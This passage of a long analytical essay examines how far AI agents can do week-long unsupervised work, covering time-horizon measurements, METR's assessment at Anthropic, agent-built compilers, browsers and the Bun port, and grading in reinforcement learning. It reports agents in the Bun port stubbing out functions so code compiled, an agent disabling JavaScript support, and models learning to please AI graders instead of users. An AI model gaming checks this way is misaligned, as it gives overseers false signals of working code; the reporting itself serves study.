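|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. Of the four implied horizons, only the 2.2 hours falls within the range of task lengths used to estimate it, and the other three are extrapolations to shorter tasks. Still, the calculation gives no reason to think that Naam has badly misread OpenAI's data.

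OpenAI recorded success on 46% of tasks in the shorter group and 35% in the longer one, much less than we would expect from an agent with a benchmark horizon of forty hours. If that agent's success rate fell with task length as steeply as Claude Mythos Preview's does, it would succeed on about 90% of the shorter tasks and 84% of the longer ones.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. The table shows similarly slow growth at 80%, but at 50% the implied horizon doubled about every five months. Even without a fitted curve, we can see that agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Agents improved quickly at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, possibly because they fail at some kinds of work regardless of length,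 or because researchers now give them harder short tasks.

### How much of the gap is real?

The biggest cause of the gap may be whose speed the human times reflect, since an expert insider may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's contractors 160 minutes. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about threefold, and Google's to about fourfold. But tenfold is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time "a human" would take. If its estimates assume a newcomer, this explanation doesn't apply.

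Impossible requests affect the estimate less. If one request in ten were impossible for anyone to carry out, agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be about 51% and 39%. The same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If one request in five were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes, still far below nine hours. Naam likewise finds that his conclusions change little under different assumptions about these requests.

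Errors in the estimated times could also shorten the 80% horizon. If the classifier mislabels some five-hour tasks as one-hour tasks and vice versa, the success rates of the two groups move closer together. The curve then flattens and reaches 80% only at a much shorter task length. Mixing easy and hard kinds of work can also flatten the curve. If OpenAI's curve had the same 50% horizon but were as steep as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon would also be 26 minutes. Flattening matters less at 50% success, where a benchmark horizon of forty hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

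Researchers' choices about which jobs to give agents could raise or lower the measured success rate. A researcher who knows that agents are bad at a job may do it without them, which keeps a likely failure out of the data. But trying an agent often takes only a minute of typing, so researchers may also hand over jobs they expect it to fail. OpenAI's September post says staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would have held the success rate down as the models improved.

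The gap is probably larger than it looks, because success is judged differently. METR's runs allow no human help, whereas OpenAI's successes may include it. OpenAI also uses an AI judge, and the automated judge built for the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as much work as people did. A program scoring a benchmark can be too strict about the form of an answer, but it won't accept a result merely because it looks finished. Counting only acceptable, unsupervised work would therefore probably put OpenAI's horizon below 16 minutes.

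Most of the 33-fold ratio plausibly comes from insiders being faster than METR's contractors, with a real gap of several times left over. But the insider's time is the right measure for someone who wants to hand over work at OpenAI, because it is how long the researcher would otherwise spend on the job.

### The research intern and the work that Claude leads

In its September post, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A few days is close to a working week, but the claim doesn't cover unsupervised open-ended projects, because the tasks are well defined and a person directs the work. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that usually fails at three-day tasks but sometimes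 finishes one could meet it.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the intern to a layer of workers around the human researchers, who decide what needs doing while several agents take on bounded pieces. OpenAI's agents were then running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek notes, this doesn't mean that they could replace three researchers.

Anthropic instead uses an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Rodriguez describes this as work that Claude does end to end, though with humans supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

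The index measures the share of work Claude leads, so it can't be converted into a task length. Claude could lead a quarter of the work by completing thousands of twenty-minute jobs or a few month-long ones. The rise from under 1% to 26% shows how quickly Anthropic's staff have changed how they work, but not that Claude can finish a week-long project alone.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at an AI company's research. Over 11 weeks, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. It studied test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

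To estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, METR used Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts from the report quoted on the blog thezvi. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

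METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its best guess, Rodriguez reports, is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

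The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the public evidence that the speed-up is smaller, at about 1.4 times. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and he allows for the one-off jump in ability that such runs usually bring. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence other than test scores, and that Anthropic redacted that evidence. If so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on whether the speed-up is closer to 1.4 or 2.

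Staff report a larger effect, but their reports are weak evidence. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate accurately how much AI helps them.

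Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would matter more soon. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It does not measure autonomy, so a company can cross it while people still direct all its most important research. In August Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

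### How short tasks add up to fast research

Suppose a researcher has a forty-hour project that divides into 150 tasks of 16 minutes each, and an agent completes 80% of them. The researcher spends three minutes describing each task and checking the result, which takes 7.5 hours. The researcher then does the 30 failed tasks by hand, which takes another 8 hours. The project takes the researcher 15.5 hours instead of 40, about 2.6 times as fast, although the agent never worked unsupervised on a task longer than 16 minutes.

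Agents can save even more time on longer tasks if they need only a little help. An agent might get stuck on a six-hour job because it is using an outdated dataset, and it would fail if left alone. A researcher who notices the problem can correct it in five minutes and still save most of the six hours, but the job no longer counts as unsupervised.

Researchers can also run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four simultaneously at their busiest, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. When a failed attempt wastes little, even a low success rate can be useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." If each idea had a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would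 be 89%, though someone would still have to come up with the ideas and recognise the good result.

The tasks that agents can't do limit the overall gain. If AI made 55% of a company's research 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days would take about 50. This could be one reason why staff at a company feel 12 times as productive while its models improve only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Experiments also need computing power, which may limit progress further.

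So far, people have supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers evidently value AI models even though the models still depend on them. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

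Dividing up an open-ended project is harder than the 150-task example suggests, because nobody can list the later tasks until the early results are known. Two outside tests therefore gave agents whole research problems. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the first, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data.

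In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The goal was measurable, and the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

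## What have the largest agent-run projects shown?

In those research tests, agents fell well short of what people had achieved. But in the first half of 2026, groups of agents wrote a C compiler and much of a web browser, and translated Bun into Rust. These projects might take people months or years, and they are the strongest evidence that agents can now do a week's work.

Most of what we know about these projects comes from the people who ran them. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that Carlini ran as a researcher at Anthropic. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) interviews the engineer behind the browser, who works for the coding company Cursor. Sumner wrote the account of the Bun port.

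| | C compiler | Web browser (FastRender) | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it, and why | Carlini, to test each new Claude model | Lin, to see how far agents could get | Sumner, to get rid of recurring memory bugs |
| Calendar time | Two weeks | About three weeks; longest run about one week | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 64 at the peak |
| Code produced | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines | Over a million lines, from 535,496 lines of Zig |
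| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Lin gave no dollar figure | About $165,000 |

### Sixteen agents and one bug

A C compiler turns programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked for one that could compile Linux, the core of many operating systems. He specified a few aspects of the design and left the rest to the agents, and he gave them no internet access. Whenever an agent ended a session, his scaffold started a new one with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes in shared files. An agent claimed a job by adding a file to a common folder, did the work on its own copy of the code, and merged the result. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem.

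Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and other feedback. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when they reached Linux, because compiling it is one enormous job. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. To get around this, Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, those files were fine. If it didn't, the program could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down which files were causing the problem. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

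Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini also added automatic checks on every change. Both additions came partway through the project, so they count as interventions.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But even at its best, it produced less efficient programs than GCC with all optimisations turned off. One step in starting Linux on an ordinary PC allows only 32 kilobytes of code, and the agents' compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but did not fully succeed.

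Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code. According to Willison (2026), he was generally impressed but argued that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### A browser that nobody could steer

The browser project came closest to running unsupervised. Lin says that after giving the system its instructions, he could stop it but not redirect it. Planning agents divided the work and assigned it to other agents. According to notes by Willison (2026), a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The notes also quote Cursor's figure of trillions of tokens. If 2,000 agents had worked throughout the longest run, their combined running time would have been 336,000 hours, or about 38 years.

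Lin chose a browser because it is ambitious but well specified, and because anyone can see how well it works. The agents had copies of the official web standards and could compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. They wrote in Rust, whose compiler rejects many mistakes before a program runs.

The result was only part of a browser. Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents...*). In a demonstration for Willison, it displayed pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN usably but a little slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because an agent had turned off JavaScript support while others were still building it. Lin says he never meant the browser for real use, so nobody had to decide whether it was acceptable.

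Lin's instructions also didn't say how much outside code the agents could use. The agents were supposed to build the browser from scratch, but they copied in an existing library for arranging items on a page. Lin thinks they should perhaps have written such parts themselves, and he blames his instructions. An open-ended brief leaves agents many more choices like this one.

The amount of code is a poor guide to how much the agents achieved. Days later, Willison (2026) reported that one engineer with one agent had built a "very solid basic renderer", a program that displays web pages, in three days with 20,000 lines of code. FastRender may well do more, but it is at least fifty times as long.

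### What a million assertions missed

Sumner began the Bun port with a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The full translation had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the scaffold divided among 64 agents.

Some of the agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so the code compiled but did nothing useful. The test suite would presumably have exposed the empty functions eventually, but Sumner noticed the pattern first and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. A few hours later the problem had stopped.

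Two days after the first full round of automatic testing, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the agents hadn't skipped any. He also read much of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and did some necessary work. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished programs, so the work never happened. In another, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut how many long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

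Of the three projects, Bun has the best claim to be acceptable work, because people depend on it. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found convincing signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost roughly $900,000, more than five times the cost of the tokens. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time.

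### The answer already existed

In all three projects, the agents could compare their work with something that already existed. Carlini's agents had GCC and existing test suites, Lin's had web standards and reference images, and Sumner's had the old Bun and its tests. Although the projects were huge, most of their goals were fixed before the agents started, and nobody had to decide what a C compiler is for or how a web page should look.

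This was partly deliberate, since Lin chose the browser for its clear specification and Sumner knew that his tests would work in any language. People also tend to publish their successes. METR warns that this biases reports of AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems, and it probably biases reports of large software projects too. We don't know how many people have tried something similar with a group of agents and thrown away the result. Carlini does report earlier failures. Previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

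### Two research questions without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These agents, by contrast, had no reference program or test suite to work from. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is working with data unlike the examples it relies on.

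The original papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had $3,000 for tokens and a separate allowance for computing, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors clearly rejected the agents' papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

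The agents had trouble deciding what to study and when to change course. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the original authors objected that a few failed attempts can't establish that. Both agents used less than half of their token budget.

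Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. We can't tell how good this feedback was, because Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test whether the reviewers would accept one.

People also helped during these runs by fixing a fault in the scaffold, extending the deadline by a day and asking the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. This help should have improved the results, so the rejections are stronger evidence against the agents' ability to do research unsupervised.

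But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The scores were so low, however, that a slight bias in grading would hardly matter. The team also repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold. The model failed in similar ways, although it used up its token budget in just over two days.

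The size of the projects is a bigger limitation. The original papers took months to produce, and although each agent got only one question from a paper, answering it may take a person much longer than a week. An agent could fail to answer it and still complete a smaller open-ended project.

### An exact score but no known solution

The NanoGPT speedrun falls in between, because progress is easy to measure but nobody knows where the next improvement will come from. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) had agents based on six models try to improve on record 78. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days.

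METR used the results to calculate each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent is better value, and with a larger one the person is. METR estimates that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work at $150 an hour. If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent has achieved after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the point where

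A(x) = x / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, meaning that after spending that much it had matched the gain of about 1.3% expected from a person with the same budget. The rest of its budget raised its total gain to only about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final gain of about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

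At 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain, a forty-hour week should yield about 2.5%, which no agent reached. Opus 4.8's 1.5% represents about 24 hours of human work. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of that gain, or 14 hours. He rejected others as brittle, such as a trick that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. He described the agents' changes in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs," though he praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data.

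This fits a pattern that Cunningham (2026) describes in *Expenditure on Agents*. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping. On NanoGPT, agents found some cheap improvements and then made little further progress, while people had kept finding new ones for two years.

The exact horizons are very uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a person could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if that gain cost $10,000. METR's estimate also leaves out much of the time people spend thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. Including it would make the agents look better. METR's scaffold was probably wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but METR doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the largest gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*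 points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which might do better.

### Who did the hard part?

The specification may have been the hard part of the big software projects, and people supplied it. The research results support this, since agents with plenty of engineering skill failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app by itself. But a clear goal isn't always enough. The NanoGPT agents had an exact measure of success and still gained less than a person might in a week. The compiler and Bun agents probably also benefited from reproducing something people already knew how to build.

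The opposing view is that agents already do months of work, and critics raise their standard each time. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for the first claim in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She estimates that agents have a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. She also argues that very long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people would struggle to share the work of debugging one test, but they can often split a month-long project into separate parts. If so, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size.

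Dividing a project can itself be difficult, though. Cotra doubts that the approach would fully work, and suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. In these cases, people did some of the dividing. Lin split the browser into several streams of work before his planning agents divided each stream into tasks, and Carlini had to find a way to divide the work of compiling Linux.

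Critics sometimes dismiss too much of this work. Human programmers also rely on standards, tests and older programs, and nobody would say that engineers who spent a year porting Bun had done only the easy part. Clients pay for work like this, and agents can now do much of it. If any part of the browser works and would have taken a person more than forty hours, Lin's agents have probably met the weakest version of the limit, which requires only one unsupervised success on a checkable task.

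The original question was already about open-ended work done without help, so requiring both doesn't raise the bar. Carlini and Sumner intervened when their agents went wrong, while Lin's agents, which nobody could correct, delivered an unfinished browser. Sumner's port is therefore better evidence of how much one engineer can do with agents than of what agents can do alone.

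## Why do agents do worse when success is hard to check?

The agents that ported Bun could run a million assertions to find out what they had broken, while those that wrote research papers had only other models' comments, and mostly responded by adding caveats. This difference in feedback could explain much of the gap between agents' results on clean technical tasks and on open-ended ones. METR first looked for such a gap in its 2025 paper on long tasks, using a property it called messiness.

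### Sixteen signs of a messy task

METR listed 16 features that are common in real work and likely to make a task harder for an agent. Some concern the setting. Conditions may change while the agent works, a resource may run out, or a mistake may be impossible to undo. The agent may also have to coordinate with others in real time or look for information that the task leaves out. Others concern how success is judged. A task is messier if its instructions don't say exactly how it will be scored, if the agent has no way to check its answer, or if a program can't do all the scoring. Each feature adds one point to a task's messiness score, which ranges from 0 to 16.

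METR's software and research tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. An agent that completed half of the tasks of a given length and messiness would complete only about a third of equally long tasks that were two points messier.

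On a curve of average steepness, we would expect success to fall from 50% to 42% if a task became about 1.5 times as long. If every further point of messiness had the same effect, writing a research paper would be as hard for an agent as a task of average messiness that was 9 to 85 times as long. A forty-hour horizon on METR's usual tasks would then shrink to between half an hour and four and a half hours for writing a paper. The 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's records of its own research is within that range, but this may be a coincidence, because the calculation extends a result from much weaker models to tasks messier than any METR rated.

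METR also compared the messier half of its longer tasks with the tidier half. Success rates were lower on the messier half but had risen about as fast as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau.

But most of the 16 features have little to do with checking, and Witkin quotes METR's statement that all its tasks could be scored automatically. The study therefore compared tidy and messy work that a program could score, so it couldn't show how agents do when only a person can judge the result.

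### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because an expert can review the same code that automated tests have checked. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the project as delivered. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix code that had passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

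METR followed this in 2026 with a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real faults in open-source software and runs tests on the result. METR showed the agents' changes to maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, and found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

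An agent that passes the tests on 70% of tasks would therefore do acceptable work on about 35%. On a curve of average steepness, a drop of that size cuts the time horizon to about a fifth. The agents in the study dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may show a smaller drop.

METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because a human developer would normally revise a change after reading the maintainer's comments, and the agents couldn't. The missing quality may take little work to add. But a maintainer's comments would be an intervention, so in an unsupervised project the rejections still count as failures. The rejections are a problem even for the weaker interpretations of the limit, which rely on automatic tests to show that the work is acceptable.

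### Sixteen attempts and a score

Automatic tests also matter while a company is training a model. In reinforcement learning, the model might attempt the same programming task 16 times, and a program runs the tests and gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. One common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive A and less likely to produce those with a negative A. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the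 task.

When answers are easy to verify, a program can score millions of attempts at little expense, and developers can train models on those scores. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe how much this training has achieved. During 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs. Bengio et al. also warn that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

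To train a model on the customer study in the same way, a company would need a score for each of 16 reports. Someone would have to read them all, and the head of sales and the head of product might rank them differently. The company might not know for a year whether following a report's advice had kept more customers. Lee points out that we struggle to judge even human workers in situations like this. Companies probably train their models less heavily on such work than on programming.

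The pattern of success fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Programming and mathematics also have precise rules and a lot of written material to learn from, so models might have done best in them anyway.

### Trying again without tests

An agent can also use tests to correct itself during a run. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and reliable tests show when it has succeeded. Within five attempts, it will find a correct solution 83% of the time. If it can't tell which attempts are correct and picks one of the five at random, its chance is still 30%. Real tests can help even more, since a failed test often shows where the fault is.

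Marcus suggests in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance comes from tools such as code interpreters and from automatic verification, more than from larger models. If so, agents should gain less on work where they can't run code or check results automatically. Marcus considers this explanation likely but doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the models, which is hard to do because a better model also makes better use of error messages.

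*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether models can improve their own work by argument alone. It used conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose a definition, look for counterexamples and revise it. For instance, if someone defines a lie as a false statement, an honest mistake is a counterexample, so the definition has to mention what the speaker believes. In the experiment, one copy of a model produced counterexamples and another repaired the definition, over thousands of cycles covering 20 concepts.

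The definitions got longer but no more accurate. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid, while a model judge accepted about twice as many as the experts did. An agent that relies on its own judgement may keep fixing faults that don't exist, and each fix can add another clause. The task itself was part of the difficulty, since some concepts never reached a stable definition. But the result resembles what happened to the research agents' papers.

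### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November 2026 update includes two tests of judgement alongside the new time horizons. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Both require skills that an agent would need to do AI research by itself.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. The same summary quotes METR's view that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem to conflict, but the bar may be lower than usefulness, so that a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. Alternatively, METR may have been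 describing a model's general standard when it referred to the bar, and judging individual designs when it assessed usefulness.

Designing an evaluation is a demanding test. A good evaluation has to measure the intended ability, leave no easy way to cheat, and be hard enough to separate strong models from slightly stronger ones. The designer may not know whether it meets these requirements until people and models have tried it. METR's own staff also make mistakes in designing evaluations, as their January repairs to the time-horizon tasks showed. Newsroom America doesn't report how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful, though that comparison would help.

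On the philosophical arguments, models fell short of human performance, though the summary doesn't include the size of the gap. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) shows one way to build such a test, using 951 critiques of short texts that defend a position on subjects such as AI safety, ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts gave each critique an overall score and rated how central its target was to the position, how successful the attack was, whether its claims were correct and clear, and how much of it was "dead weight" that had nothing to do with criticising the position.

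Once experts have rated a set of critiques, a model can rate the same ones. One way to score the model is to check whether it ranks pairs of critiques of the same text in the same order as the experts. This gives a numerical score for judgement, but it measures agreement with those particular experts, so a model could lose marks for a defensible opinion.

More capable models generally did better on this dataset, but letting them reason at length before answering usually didn't help. In mathematics, by contrast, training models to reason has brought large gains. Models may have learned to check the steps of a calculation without getting better at judging an argument. The experts' ratings may also depend partly on taste, which more reasoning wouldn't help a model predict.

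Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the experiment with the NeurIPS questions, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. The new tests support the same conclusion on different tasks. They are relevant to the strong reading of the limit because people set the standard, but only to the part about open-endedness. Judging an argument may take a few minutes, so a model's failure to do it well is weak evidence about how long a project it can manage.

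### The same curve with a delay?

An optimist could reply that judgement is improving as fast as other abilities but started further behind. METR found this pattern on its messier tasks in 2025, and the rated arguments fit it too, since their scores rose with general capability. In evaluation design, newer models such as Opus 5.5 marginally meet a standard that models from a year earlier clearly failed to meet. At OpenAI, agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

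Some users also report better judgement in the newest models. In *AI #196*, thezvi quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds Google's latest Gemini models unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis. She says they pick out the right features of the results and sometimes suggest follow-ups she hadn't thought of. This is one person's experience with experiments she chose and checked, so it is evidence that the models are good assistants but doesn't show that they can work unsupervised.

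If the optimists are right, even a large gap would close quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon for real work doubled every four months. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but he argues that the gap is growing. If the horizon for real work doubled every six months instead, five doublings would take 30 months, and the benchmarks would have moved much further ahead by then. METR's study of maintainers weakly supports this view, because the share of changes maintainers would accept seemed to rise more slowly than the share that passed the tests.

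Much of the evidence for a simple delay also comes from work whose success is fairly easy to check. Programs scored METR's messier tasks, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The evaluation designs are better evidence because people judged them, but two verbal ratings, "clearly below" and "borderline above", can show progress without showing how fast it is or whether it will continue. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

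### Can models do the marking?

Companies could also train on open-ended work by having a model score it. For example, an expert might write a list of requirements for a report on departing customers, and a second model would grade each of the 16 attempts against that list. The grades would replace the test results in the formula.

A generous grader isn't necessarily a problem. The formula subtracts the group's average, so adding the same amount to every grade changes nothing. The grader mainly has to put the attempts in the right order. CAIS's automated judge passed far too much freelance work but still ranked the models nearly as people did. Ranking attempts by the same model at the same task is harder, though, because the differences are smaller. Drucker and Mahowald's results are somewhat encouraging here. Their judge was too lenient, but its verdicts on individual counterexamples agreed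 moderately well with the experts' verdicts, and the experts themselves agreed only moderately with one another. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* suggests that graders will improve as models do, but that giving a grader more time to think may not help much.

Consistent grading errors are more dangerous than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many attempts. Suppose 2 of the 16 reports are good and another 2 only look good, with confident conclusions drawn from the wrong customers. If the grader passes all four, each gets the same A of 1.73, and training strengthens the habits behind the bad reports as much as those behind the good ones. If reports that only look good are easier to write, later attempts will probably contain more of them, and the grader's scores will keep rising.

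Models may already be learning to satisfy AI graders instead of users. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. A company could test for the problem by having people regularly regrade a sample of the work during training. If the AI grader's scores rose while the human scores stayed flat, the model would be learning to get higher scores from the grader without doing better work.

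## What do agents miss when context is not written down?

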